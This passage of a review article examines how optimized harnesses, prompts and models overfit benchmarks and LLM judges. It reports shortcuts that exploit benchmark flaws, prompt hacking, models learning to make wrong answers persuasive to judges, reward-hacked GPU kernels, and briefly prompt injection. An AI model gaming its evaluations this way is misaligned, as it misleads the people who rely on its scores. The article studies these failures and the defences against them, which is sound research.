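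For the third version, the agent searches the evolved code, prompts and traces for anything that exploits a pattern in the benchmark, including fixed answers, lookup tables and thresholds fitted to the benchmark's statistics. It disables each one with the smallest edit it can and leaves the rest of the harness unchanged. A person reviews both steps.

Meta-Harness uses a coding agent that reads the full record of earlier attempts. In one test on 48 bug-fixing tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, with the small model Qwen3-4B inside the harness, the score rose by 27.1 points, or 13 tasks.

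The evolved harness warns the model when an edit command has changed nothing, which should help with almost any programming task. It also complains when a fix adds 12 or more lines or deletes 8 or more, because successful fixes in the search set were short. A correct but longer fix elsewhere would set off the same complaint, so the agent disabled this rule in the third version. The evolved harness made 1.44 times as many model calls as the original, so the second version got three attempts at each task instead of two. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

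| Version | Extra tasks solved, compared with the original | Step from the line above | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, two attempts | 0 | | |
| Original, three attempts | 3 | 3 (extra compute) | 23% |
| Evolved, size rule disabled | 10 | 7 (remainder) | 54% |
| Evolved | 13 | 3 (overfitting) | 23% |

A single task is worth almost 8% of the gain, so the split is approximate.

Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 settings, each a combination of a benchmark, a model and an optimizer. They used 11 models and three optimizers (Meta-Harness, SkillOpt and AHE). SkillOpt edits only a document of written guidance, while AHE edits prompts, tools, skills and memory. The gain on the search set was statistically significant in 21 settings. In these, overfitting explained an average of 54% of the gain, and extra compute explained an average of 14%. Together, they explained more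 than half of the gain in 14 settings.

Averages for each benchmark, calculated from the published results, differ enormously:

| Benchmark | Settings with a significant gain | Overfitting | Extra compute | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld: household chores in a text game | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath: multiple-choice questions on research mathematics | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE: finding many varied associations | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
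| SWE-bench Verified: fixing bugs in real software | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

ALFWorld and LiveMath supply 13 of the 21 settings, so the 54% figure depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks.

CREATE rewards large collections of good and varied answers, so the harness evolved by Meta-Harness makes 20 model calls per question. The gain from extra calls probably holds on new questions, but a team could get much of it without paying for a search, by running the original harness more times. In one of the three CREATE settings, the original harness with equal compute scored higher than the evolved one.

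### A perfect score without the model

The clearest example of overfitting comes from ALFWorld, where an agent must find objects, heat, cool or clean them, and put them in the right place. With its original harness, the tiny model Qwen3.5-0.8B solved none of the 50 search games. Meta-Harness expanded the harness from 66 lines of code to 503, and the new version solved all 50 without ever calling the model. The new code parses the task with fixed text patterns, looks up where each of 47 objects is likely to be, and sends anything that needs heating to the microwave and anything that needs cooling to the fridge.

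This program also solved 93.3% of 120 held-out games, which Ding and colleagues had deliberately made different from the search set. Only 25 were new examples of the search set's task types in familiar rooms. Another 20 took place in a bedroom, which the search set lacked, and the other 75 involved three new types of task. The program still worked because every game uses the same simulator, with the same commands, appliances and object names.

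The search set contained no cooling tasks, but the evolved code has a rule for them. The optimizer's model, Claude Opus 4.8, could have worked out from common sense that cooling something calls for a fridge. But ALFWorld is a well-known benchmark, and Ding and colleagues suggest that the model already knew a lot about it. Withholding some task types from the search set does little to test generalization if the model that writes the code has seen the benchmark before.

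LiveMath has a simpler flaw. In 21 of its 35 search questions, one option states that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proven, and that option is always the right answer. All three optimizers found this pattern. Meta-Harness wrote code to find the sentence and select it, SkillOpt made it the default choice, and AHE added an instruction about it to the system prompt. The same kind of option appears in 53 of the 124 held-out questions and is always correct there too. The Meta-Harness version for Qwen3.5-0.8B got all 53 of these right, but only 22 of the other 71. Selecting this option therefore accounts for most of its overall held-out score of about 60%, which could otherwise be mistaken for moderate skill at mathematics.

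Ding and colleagues also tried choosing among candidates by validation score instead of search score in the 16 Meta-Harness settings. This raised the average held-out score by 8.0 points on ALFWorld, 8.5 on SWE-bench and 0.8 on LiveMath, and lowered it slightly on CREATE. The held-out score rose in ten settings and fell in six. In 14 of the 16, the held-out gain was still smaller than the search-set gain. Validation could hardly have helped on LiveMath, because the validation questions also contain the giveaway option.

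### How far to trust the split

The overfitting share is a minimum, because the agent can disable only the shortcuts it recognizes and can remove cleanly. Planting known shortcuts in some harnesses would show how many the agent misses, but the study didn't test this.

Whether something counts as a shortcut also depends on how the harness will be used. Mugs are often near the coffee machine in real kitchens, and if a team's future tasks all came from the ALFWorld simulator, a program that solved them without a model would be cheap to run and work very well. In the furniture shop, always looking up the order before issuing a refund is good engineering, but approving every refund for a dining chair because all the chair complaints in August were genuine is risky, since some in September may not be. Someone who knows the application has to decide which patterns will last.

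The remainder may not transfer either. For Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3-Coder-30B on SWE-bench, the method detected no shortcuts or extra compute, so it attributed the whole gain to the remainder. But both evolved harnesses did worse than the original on held-out tasks. Ding and colleagues therefore call the remainder an upper limit on generalizable improvement.

Luck in selection could explain such reversals. The two gains were 8.3 and 12.5 points, or 4 and 6 tasks out of 48. With 48 tasks and a pass rate near 50%, a single score has a standard error of about 7 points, and Meta-Harness picks the highest of many scores, which favors lucky ones. This bias, known as the winner's curse, still inflates the gain that remains after disabling shortcuts and matching compute. The significance test doesn't correct for it, because it compares the winner with the original as if there had been no other candidates.

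### New datasets and outside suites

In a more demanding test of transfer, Lee and colleagues used Meta-Harness to search for a text-classification harness on three datasets, covering criminal charges, medical symptoms and chemical reactions. The harness receives labelled examples one at a time and selects what to store and what to show the model. They then ran the resulting harness on nine other datasets, for tasks such as sorting news and bank queries. It averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for ACE, a hand-designed memory system, and 69.6% for showing the model 32 examples.

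Testing on new datasets could have exposed a harness that had memorized answers to the search datasets, because those answers would be useless on the new ones. The harness still learns each new dataset from its labelled examples, but it carries over a method for using them. That method isn't better on every dataset. ACE beat the harness by 7 points on labelling financial figures and also did better on two other datasets.

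A second search used 250 olympiad problems and produced a harness that finds similar solved problems to show the model. On 200 new problems, it raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points compared with no retrieval. Lee and colleagues had used one of the five models in this test to select the harness, so only four were new, although they describe all five as held out. The harness beat ordinary keyword retrieval by 1.3 points, so most of the benefit came from having retrieval at all.

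A third Meta-Harness experiment, on command-line tasks, used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final score, so its score of 76.4% doesn't measure performance on unseen tasks. Lee and colleagues checked the code by hand and searched it for text copied from particular tasks, but a text search would miss a rule like the limit on the size of bug fixes, because the rule doesn't name any task.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemoHarness*, tried a wider range of outside tests. Their system stores diagnoses of past runs and uses the most similar ones to adjust the harness for each new case. They ran separate searches on command-line tasks, financial analysis and competitive programming, then tested each result on six other suites with the model GPT-5.3-Codex (scores in percent):

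| Outside suite | Original harness | From command-line tasks | From finance | From programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMLU (general knowledge) | 81.8 | 84.8 | 81.8 | 87.9 |
| HumanEvalFix (repairing code) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| StrongREJECT (refusing harmful requests) | 87.9 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| Reasoning Gym, easy | 94.7 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 94.7 |
| LawBench (legal knowledge) | 67.5 | 67.6 | 68.2 | 66.9 |
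| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 70.6 | 76.5 | 70.6 | 70.6 |

Eight of the 18 scores rose, nine stayed the same and one fell slightly. The tests could have revealed a harness that worked only on its own benchmark, so the lack of serious losses is mildly encouraging. But the gains may be very small in absolute terms. For example, a rise from 70.6% to 76.5% would match going from 12 to 13 correct answers out of 17. Huang and colleagues report no confidence intervals and acknowledge that their main command-line test has only 18 tasks. The 8.4-point gain on that test amounts to about one and a half tasks.

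### New people and new repositories

*AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmarks for search and testing but drew the cases from different groups. GAIA2 tests assistants in a simulated smartphone, and each of its "universes" represents the digital life of one fictional person. AutoSaddler searched on the 75 tasks in Universe 29, chose among candidates on Universe 30, and was tested on 300 tasks from three other universes. The average score rose from 53.0% to 62.0%. On SWE-bench Pro, it searched on one Python project, selected on projects in Go and JavaScript, and raised the score on three other projects from 37.3% to 46.9%.

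Park and colleagues repeated the search on Universe 24 to check that the result didn't depend on Universe 29. The new harness scored 57.4% on Universe 22, up 5.9 points from the original's 51.5%. Harnesses from two searches on Universe 29 scored 60.7% and 58.6%. Universe 22 has 112 tasks, so 5.9 points is six or seven tasks per run. All three searches improved on the original, which makes luck a less likely explanation than it would be for any one of them.

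These splits can show whether a harness has memorized one person's contacts or one project's file names, but not whether it depends on GAIA2 itself, because every universe runs on the same simulated phone. A patch that works around a quirk in one of the simulator's tools would help in every universe without helping real users.

Checking changes on a different group of tasks seems to have been essential. When Park and colleagues removed the check on the development universe, the score on Universe 22 fell from 60.7% to 50.0%, below the original harness. Without the step that reviews what each patch fixed and broke, it fell further, to 44.9%. In the version without either safeguard, one patch forced the agent to use a new tool for progress messages whenever it tried to message the user. The failure rate on previously solved development tasks rose from 8% to 22%.

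Patches that only changed instructions fixed 58% of failing training tasks, about the same as the 55% fixed by patches that changed what the code could do. But they broke 17% of passing tasks, compared with 8%. A new tool affects only the runs that use it, whereas a new instruction can influence every run.

In the same tests, Meta-Harness ended 0.2 points above the original on GAIA2 and 2.0 points below it on SWE-bench Pro. Park and colleagues had to adapt the method to harnesses spread over many files, so these results are weak evidence against it in general.

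### More revision without improvement

In *BOXBOX* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), optimizing the harness in advance made the results worse. In each task, an agent has four hours to make a real software project run faster without breaking it. The optimizer revised the harness 24 times using 40 training tasks, and Tan and colleagues compared versions 8, 16 and 24 on 10 validation tasks. Version 24 did best, but on 50 held-out tasks its typical speedup was 1.28 times, compared with 1.44 times for the original harness.

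Even the training scores showed little sign of progress, whereas ordinary overfitting would have raised them. The average speedup was 1.086 in the first pass through the training tasks, 1.062 in the second and 1.069 in the third.

One revision addressed a problem seen in training but failed on a held-out task. During training, the agent sometimes mistook random variation in timing for a speedup, so the optimizer added a check that blocked any submission not supported by repeated measurements. On the held-out task, the agent saved its measurements in the project folder, but the check looked in its parent folder. As a result, the check blocked 473 submissions over 3 hours and 46 minutes, nearly all the time allowed.

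The training runs lasted 45 minutes, compared with four hours in the test, so some of the loss may come from optimizing the harness for shorter runs. Tan and colleagues also report only one such search. The result shows that more rounds don't guarantee a better harness, but not how often more rounds fail to help.

BOXBOX avoids the transfer problem by letting the agent revise its harness during a task. This achieved a 1.70x speedup, with reviews taking a median of 2.1% of the time. Because the agent adapts the harness to its current task, the result doesn't show whether any of the revisions would help with the next one.

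### Breaking fewer successes

A new harness can fix many failures and still lower the score by breaking tasks that used to work. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, give the condition for a net gain. Let p be the original success rate, r the share of failures that the new harness rescues, and q the share of successes that it breaks. Then

change in score = (1 − p)r − pq,

which is positive only if q < r(1 − p)/p. If the original succeeds half the time, the new harness can break successes at almost the rate at which it rescues failures. If the original succeeds 90% of the time, q has to stay below one ninth of r. Good applications are therefore hard to improve and easy to damage.

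TransHarness tries to keep q low by making the harness intervene only in certain situations. It builds its rules in four steps:

1. A model compares a successful and a failed run of the same task, finds the decision that made the difference, and writes a rule. The rule has a trigger, which determines when it applies, and guidance on what the agent should check.
2. A second model reviews the rule. For example, one rule told the agent to run the existing tests and fix any failures. The reviewer limited the fixes to failures caused by the agent's own change.
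3. A program tries the trigger on recorded runs of other tasks. It rejects rules that fire almost everywhere, and those that single out successful runs more often than failed ones.
4. A final check rejects rules that depend on the original task's solution, or that demand a correction without a failed check or an explicit requirement to justify it.

Xia and colleagues built the rules from 300 runs on 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks (the search set) and tested them on two other benchmarks, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1. None of DeepSWE's 91 code repositories appears in the search set. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with a lightweight harness originally succeeded in 248 of 339 runs on DeepSWE. TransHarness turned 44 of the 91 failed runs into successes and 33 of the successful runs into failures, a net gain of 3.2 percentage points. Meta-Harness fixed about 43 failed runs but made about 57 successful ones fail,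 so it lost 4.1 points on DeepSWE, although it had gained 2.0 points on the search set.

The comparison puts Meta-Harness at a disadvantage because it could test only one candidate here instead of its usual 60 or so. Chance also explains some of the newly solved and newly failed tasks, since the unchanged harness solved between 80 and 85 of the 113 tasks depending on the run.

Scores rose in all twelve combinations of model, harness and benchmark, by 1.1 to 7.9 points. The individual gains are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is −2.4 to 8.8 points for the 3.2-point gain, and −1.1 to 12.4 points for the best Terminal-Bench result, a rise from 89.9% to 95.5%. The twelve results aren't independent, because they share tasks and models, but together they are better evidence of a small positive effect than any one of them.

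Another experiment supports the idea behind the rules. Xia and colleagues kept the triggers but replaced the advice on what to check with instructions for a particular fix. The score on DeepSWE fell to 65.5%, below the original harness's 73.2%. A fix that worked on one task often doesn't suit another, while a reminder to check the work against the requirements can lead to a different fix each time.

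### Designs that could detect memorized patterns

Each way of separating search and test cases can expose some memorized patterns and miss others:

| Design | Used for | Could expose | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cases for search and test | Meta-Harness on command-line tasks | Nothing | Every memorized pattern |
| Held-out cases built the same way | LiveMath | Answers to individual questions | A flaw that recurs throughout the benchmark |
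| Different people, repositories or task types | AutoSaddler on GAIA2 and SWE-bench Pro; ALFWorld | Details of one person or project | Quirks of the shared simulator or tools |
| Different datasets or benchmarks | Meta-Harness on nine datasets; MemoHarness; TransHarness | Quirks of the search benchmark | Flaws that both benchmarks share |
| Suspected shortcuts disabled | Harness-Delta Attribution | Any pattern that the reviewers recognize | Patterns spread through the code |

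Even a different public benchmark may be in the training data of the optimizer's model. Recent cases from a team's own traffic are safer because they are unlikely to be in that data.

An easy way to check a suspected pattern is to split the held-out cases by whether they contain it, as with the giveaway option in LiveMath. The furniture shop could check a rule about dining chairs the same way, by scoring complaints about chairs separately from all other complaints.

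## Experiments on overfitting to the judge

There are two ways the judge's score can rise without the furniture shop's bot getting better. The judge may give high marks to bad replies, for example because it fails to detect that a confidently stated refund is the wrong amount. Or it may rate clarity correctly while the bot stops citing the returns policy, which the judge's instructions don't cover. A more accurate judge would fix the first problem, but the second needs a separate score for whether the bot cites the policy.

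### Prompts that narrow the task

PrefPO is a prompt optimizer from Distyl AI. It runs two prompts, has a language model choose the output that better meets written criteria, and rewrites the losing prompt using that model's comments. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) compared it with TextGrad on 148 writing tasks from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences. They kept only tasks that GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 attempts. Each optimizer rewrote the prompt for each task separately.

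Both optimizers raised the share of single attempts in which GPT-4o met all of a task's criteria, from 39.9% with the original prompts to about 92%. But many of the new prompts set narrower requirements than the task did. One task required at least 50 sentences, and TextGrad's prompt required exactly 65. Other prompts banned words that the task allowed. Singhal and colleagues call this prompt hacking. A text of 65 sentences does meet the requirement, so the checking program doesn't mark it down. Similarly, an optimizer that has to keep the shop's replies under 150 words might set the limit at 60. Every reply would pass, but customers with complicated complaints would get incomplete explanations.

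A separate judge, GPT-4.1, counted such prompts by classifying each prompt three times and taking the majority vote. It flagged 85.8% of TextGrad's prompts, 37.2% of PrefPO's, and 12.8% of the original prompts, which no optimizer had changed. One of the flagged originals only asked for a response in English. The absolute rates are therefore too high, and the difference between the optimizers is more informative. For a version of PrefPO instructed to make minimal changes, the rate fell to 31%, but that version also solved fewer tasks reliably.

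To check the judge's ratings, sixteen researchers and engineers at Distyl rated prompts for ten of the tasks on readability, level of detail and ease of maintenance. Like the judge, they preferred PrefPO's prompts, by 3.53 points out of 6 to 2.60, but they agreed with each other only slightly more than they would by chance (0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). No person checked the judge's hacking flags. The judge's three votes were unanimous for 83% of TextGrad's prompts, but a judge with a fixed bias would be just as consistent.

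TextGrad's prompts were also 14.7 times as long as the originals on average, compared with 4.7 times for PrefPO's, so they plausibly contained more needless restrictions. Nobody rated the resulting texts, so it is unknown how much those restrictions harmed the writing.

### Wrong answers that the judge accepts

Judges can also overrate plain mistakes. In 2024, Pan and colleagues had already observed, in *Spontaneous reward hacking in iterative self-refinement*, that scores inflate when one model both writes and judges successive drafts. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the size of the effect on questions with known answers, and tested whether the mistakes also fool other judges. The main experiment used the small model Qwen3 4B and school mathematics problems:

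1. The model answers each of 128 problems four times.
2. The same model judges whether each answer is right, without seeing the correct one.
3. Training makes the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.
4. After two rounds of this, a program compares the model's answers to 1,319 test problems with the answer key, which neither the judge nor the training ever uses.

The judge's pass rate on the test problems rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share of correct answers went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The model had learned to make wrong answers look right. The judge accepted 65% of them before training and 91% afterwards. In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's scores didn't inflate, so the cause was the judge's reward, not the training method.

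An accuracy of 20% is unnaturally low. With room to reason, Qwen3 models get around 80% of such problems right, but Zhou made them answer in a format that suppresses reasoning. This matters because a judge can only overrate wrong answers. Let a be the accuracy, t the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong ones. The pass rate is at + (1 − a)f, so

gap = (1 − a)f − a(1 − t),

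which can never exceed 1 − a. At 21% accuracy the gap could reach 79 points, and Zhou measured 73.5. In a test where the model could reason and started at 84% accuracy, the gap could reach 16 points and came to 8.6. On a set of factual questions that the model answered correctly 89% of the time, the judge's pass rate was slightly below the truth.

The 73.5-point gap is therefore the result of a stress test, and a team whose application already does well can expect a much smaller gap on average. But even in the 84% setting, the judge ended up accepting 54% of wrong answers, so a team that relied on it to find bad replies would miss more than half of them.

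Inflation isn't inevitable either. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B, it appeared in three of five runs.

All of these runs changed the model's weights. Another of Zhou's experiments is more relevant to teams that rewrite prompts or code, because it only selected among the model's outputs. The smaller Qwen3 1.7B wrote 16 solutions to each of 120 programming problems and judged them itself. The judge's pass rate was 20 points above the true rate for solutions picked at random, and 59 points above it for the solutions the judge rated highest of the 16. Choosing the judge's favorite instead of a random solution raised the share that passed hidden tests only from 27% to 29%.

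Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, ran a loop that looks even more like a production optimizer. In each of 12 rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight versions of a short program, and the best two became the starting point for the next round. Half of the score came from visible tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8, acting as judge in a widely used testing package set up as its documentation recommends.

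One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. In two runs, the judge gave at least 0.8 out of 1 to 90 and 93 of the 96 programs, although they failed hidden tests. The winning program joined 1–2 and 3–4 into 1–4, although those intervals don't touch. The judge found the faulty line, correctly described what it did, and gave it as a reason for full marks. On a second task, about 40 of 96 programs got undeserved high scores, but both runs ended with correct code. On the other two tasks, Sonnet wrote correct programs from the first round, so the judge had no faulty programs to overrate.

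A cheaper judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, overrated only 4 of 96 programs on the interval task. Gozel then had both judges attempt the task three times each, and Haiku solved it every time while Opus solved it once. A generally stronger model can evidently be a worse judge of a particular task.

The study is small, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. A preset rule for admitting tasks would also have excluded all four tasks. Gozel discloses this and has published the run records, so the individual failures are easy to check.

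### A requirement left out of the score

A prompt usually contains several requirements, but the optimizer's score may cover only one. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, tested what happens to the others. They ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad three times each on three tasks, then repeated all 27 runs with a safeguard, for a total of 54. Claude Haiku 4.5 performed the tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the prompts. Han and Kim chose their hypotheses and measures in advance and scored everything with fixed rules, so errors by a judge could not affect the results.

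The large effects all came from a version of HotpotQA that supplies the Wikipedia paragraphs. The original prompt required the model to return only a single JSON object (a format other software can read). It also required the model to cite only paragraphs from the input, say when the evidence was missing, and keep answers to at most 20 words. The optimizers' score counted only exact matches with the expected answer.

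Exact match rose by 21 to 34 points on the 450 test cases, but citation validity seemed to fall by 10.7 to 41.6 points, counting newly broken cases minus newly repaired ones. All three optimizers met the criterion, set in advance, for having damaged requirements that nobody scored.

Han and Kim then noticed that violations of the citation, length and missing-evidence rules rose and fell together, which suggested a single cause. Their checking code counted any response without a readable JSON object as breaking all of these rules, and such responses accounted for 1,092 of the 1,110 new citation violations. The optimized prompts had led the model to reason at length before answering, but the experiment limited responses to 200 tokens. All the unreadable responses were exactly 200 tokens long because the model had reached the limit before giving its answer.

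To test this explanation, they ran the same HotpotQA prompts again with a limit of 1,024 tokens:

| Measure | Token limit | Original prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 200 | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| | 1,024 | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| Responses with no readable answer | 200 | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| | 1,024 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
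| Net change in valid citations, in points | 200 | | −22.3 | −41.6 | −10.7 |
| | 1,024 | | +3.6 | +3.3 | +2.2 |

With a higher token limit, citations were slightly better than under the original prompt, and MIPROv2 went from the worst optimizer to the best. The 200-token limit had also applied during optimization, but the optimizers still selected prompts that lost up to 47% of the answers, because reasoning made the remaining answers so much more accurate.

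Adherence to the output format did suffer. Even with the higher limit, between 26% and 62% of responses began with reasoning, although the prompt still asked for a JSON object and nothing else. The exact-match score didn't reflect this because the scoring code skipped the reasoning and read the first object it found. A stricter program would reject all of those responses. With the original prompt, the model also broke the rule in over 90% of its responses, but mostly by wrapping the object in code formatting, which is easier for software to remove than several sentences of reasoning.

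The key phrase of the requirement survived in 61 of 63 cases, so a person checking the new prompts for deleted rules would have found almost none.

Han and Kim also tried two acceptance gates. A gate counted as a success if it removed at least half of the new violations and lowered exact match by no more than one point. Neither gate met this standard.

The first gate tested the top three prompts from each finished run and rejected any that did worse on even one requirement. On HotpotQA it rejected all 21 optimized prompts and went back to the original, which erased the gain in accuracy. Most of the violations it flagged were cut-off answers. The rule was also too strict for 150 to 200 test cases. In three runs, even the original prompt failed when compared with its own earlier results, because one or two cases had come out differently.

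During the search, the second gate gave a score of zero to any output that broke a requirement. Because the original prompt nearly always broke the format rule, MIPROv2 started from a score close to zero, and it returned the original prompt in all six runs on the two question-answering tasks. On HotpotQA, GEPA and TextGrad produced output with far fewer violations, but GEPA lost 6 points of exact match and TextGrad lost 14. Violations fell by 28% to 69% depending on the requirement, and most of these reductions fell short of the target.

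Raising the token limit fixed the citations without reducing accuracy, but made responses longer. Neither gate could have produced this fix, because the limit was set outside the prompt. When several requirements fail at once, a team should look for a shared cause before adding a penalty for each one.

The optimized prompts did little damage on the other two tasks. They made the model slightly better at recognizing unanswerable questions on SQuAD 2.0, another question-answering test, and barely changed its score on IFEval. The study used one task model, explored at most ten prompts per run, and could easily have missed side effects smaller than about 15 points. It is therefore good evidence that optimizers don't generally cause severe harm to whatever they aren't scored on, but it can't rule out modest harm.

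### Less reward hacking after optimization

Optimization may even make reward hacking rarer. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent rewrote the code of another for eight days. The second agent's job was to improve programs, such as those that train machine-learning models, and it saw a public score for each attempt. The system kept a rewrite only if the resulting programs did better on private data that the second agent never saw, and it accepted seven of 99 rewrites.

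Srikanth and colleagues then gave three versions of the agent a kind of task the search had not used, writing faster GPU kernels (small programs that do the heavy arithmetic in a neural network). The agent saw only how fast a kernel ran by itself. Afterwards, the researchers used the kernel to train a real network. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it had seemed more than 2% faster by itself but crashed or kept less than half of its speedup in training.

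The rate was 55% for the starting agent, 39% for an intermediate version and 32% for the final one. It was also 39% for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years.

The test had 38 combinations of kernel and network, so the drop from 55% to 32% is a change from 21 cases to 12. If the combinations were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 11 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop, but the possibility isn't negligible. The figures also come from a single line of descent, although the team ran the whole process three times.

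More importantly for teams that use judges, the selection step didn't use one. Private scores on real tasks determined which rewrites were kept, so an agent would have gained little by exploiting its public score. The result supports keeping the public and private scores separate. It doesn't show that optimizing against a judge reduces reward hacking, or that a loop without private data would have had the same effect.

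The definition of hacking is also broad enough to include a kernel written in good faith that happens to slow down inside a larger program, so a lower hacking rate may only mean that the agent became a better engineer.

It is unclear which rewrite made the difference. One that may have helped is a reminder, added to every code-writing prompt, that hidden data will decide the score. Another addition was meant to avoid choosing attempts with lucky scores, but a replay of the runs showed that it never changed a choice. The final agent also patches a faulty scoring script in which one failed test case had made all the others fail. The repair looks legitimate, but the same access would have allowed the agent to change the script to inflate its score.

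### A different judge for the final report

A team can use one judge during the search and another for the final report. Zhou's data allow an estimate of how much this helps, because several models judged the same answers from before and after training. The table shows the pass rates each model would have reported in one training run, calculated from the published acceptance rates. True accuracy was about 21% before training and 20% after.

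| Final judge | Pass rate before | Pass rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the judge used in training | 72% | 92% |
| Qwen3 14B | 65% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 58% |
| Three judges from different families, all of which must accept | 50% | 57% |
| Qwen3 4B, solving the problem itself first | 21% | 20% |

All the other judges that graded the answers in the ordinary way also showed a false gain, though a smaller one. Llama showed the smallest, partly because it accepted fewer of the right answers after training. Requiring judges from three model families to agree was no better than using Llama alone, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

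Putting all three judges into the training reward backfired. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by Qwen3 14B, which was not part of that reward, rose from 56% to 85%. A panel of judges is therefore more useful in the final report if it has never been used in optimization.

Some pairs of judges share more errors than others. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained models against separate, fixed judges. Wrong answers that exploited the larger judges also partly fooled a small Llama model, but those that exploited the smallest judge hardly fooled it.

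A new judge with the old instructions also won't enforce a requirement that those instructions omit. It would have passed Han and Kim's responses, as their scoring code did, unless someone had added an instruction to reject text outside the JSON object.

### Reasoning before the verdict

The last row of the table shows by far the best result, from the same model that performed so badly in the first row. The difference is that in the last row, the judge worked out its own answer and accepted only answers that matched it.

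Just asking the judge for reasoning doesn't achieve this. When Zhou told the judge to recalculate the answer, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong ones. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%. The model's answer was visible in both cases. Apparently a judge that reads a solution first tends to follow it, so its supposedly independent calculation reaches the same answer.

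When the training reward came from a version of the judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented the false gain, but the model's accuracy stayed flat.

Asking for the explanation before the score is a weaker form of the same idea, but it can still help. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports that of several changes to a judge, only this one reliably improved its agreement with reference scores. However, Wahi's judge scored ordinary cases, while Zhou's scored answers that training had selected for persuasiveness.

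Few teams get the stronger form by default. Gozel examined 24 judge setups from eight popular software packages, and none made the judge commit to its own answer before seeing the candidate answer. Nine told the judge to work through the problem while looking at the candidate answer, the version that failed in Zhou's test.

The method depends on the judge's ability to solve the problem. A judge that answers independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so it accepts wrong answers no more often than it gets such problems wrong. On Gozel's interval task, the judge's program was correct, and the number of overrated programs fell from 90 and 93 to zero. On the second task, the judge's program was wrong, and the number rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. In one of those runs, the final programs passed 67% of the hidden tests, exactly the same share as the judge's solution,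 although the score was 0.99.

Zhou found the same dependence in the programming experiment. With 16 solutions to choose from, answering first cut the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge but widened it from 59 to 64 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) reports that a judge with too little ability at a task can make worse acceptance decisions than random choice.

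A team can check this cheaply by having the judge solve a few cases with known answers. Gozel's check cost pennies and correctly predicted where having the judge answer first would help. *Competence, Not Accuracy* adds that the cases should be new to the judge, which rules out well-known benchmarks.

Many outputs have no single right answer. The furniture shop's judge could calculate the refund from the order and the returns policy before it reads the bot's reply, and then compare the two amounts, but it can't calculate a correct tone to compare with the reply's.

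### Recalibrating the judge

Human ratings can help correct a judge where no answer key exists. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), researchers added examples from 20 expert-rated samples to a judge's prompt. Agreement with the experts on ten other samples rose from 0.80 to 0.86. When rating the completeness of answers, the judge was one step too strict or too lenient seven times before the change and five times after it. With only ten samples, either improvement could easily be due to chance.

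A single correction may also become less effective as the conversations change. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, call this judge drift and note that it can happen even if the judge stays the same. Their system compares the judge's scores with incoming human ratings and periodically uses an optimizer such as GEPA to rewrite the judge's prompt.

The researchers tested it on German and English shopping conversations that people had rated for bias, toxicity and personalization. Each run covered 500 conversation turns. On the standard schedule, the optimizer could revise the prompt up to six times, using only the ratings it had received by then. When the researchers deliberately changed the mix of ratings, repeated revision could restore the judge's accuracy. No optimizer or schedule was best for both judges, so a team would have to test the options on its own traffic.

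Kleinkop and colleagues took their feedback from the dataset, so a human rating was available for every turn at once. A real shop's expert ratings would be scarcer and arrive more slowly. The experiments also didn't optimize the replies against the judge. In a loop that does, each accepted version of the bot may bring new kinds of overrated reply, which ratings of the previous version's conversations can't reveal, so the experts need to rate the current version's replies, including some of those the judge scored highest.

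## Experiments on hardening against unseen attacks

Teams also use the loop to make an application harder to attack. Someone finds an attack that works, a language model writes variants of it, and the team retrains a filter or the application's own model on them. The retrained version usually stops the original attack. Its success rate against later attacks ranges from nearly 100% to almost zero, depending on how much they differ from the original and whether the attacker could practise on the retrained version.

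### From one attack to a retrained filter

A jailbreak comes from the user. In a prompt injection, an attacker instead plants instructions in something the application will read, such as a web page or an email. If the furniture shop's bot reads product reviews, an attacker might post a review with instructions to send a customer's address to a stranger.

The team learns of attacks from customer traffic, hired testers, published research and language models trained to write them. Tang describes an automated search for weaknesses in a Hungarian bank's loan assistant, which had an 18-line code of conduct. The search found injections, jailbreaks and situations the code of conduct didn't cover, and the bank fixed them before launch. Britain's AI Security Institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's products, and some of the fixes were changes to the product's code or to how it enforces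 policies, rather than retraining.

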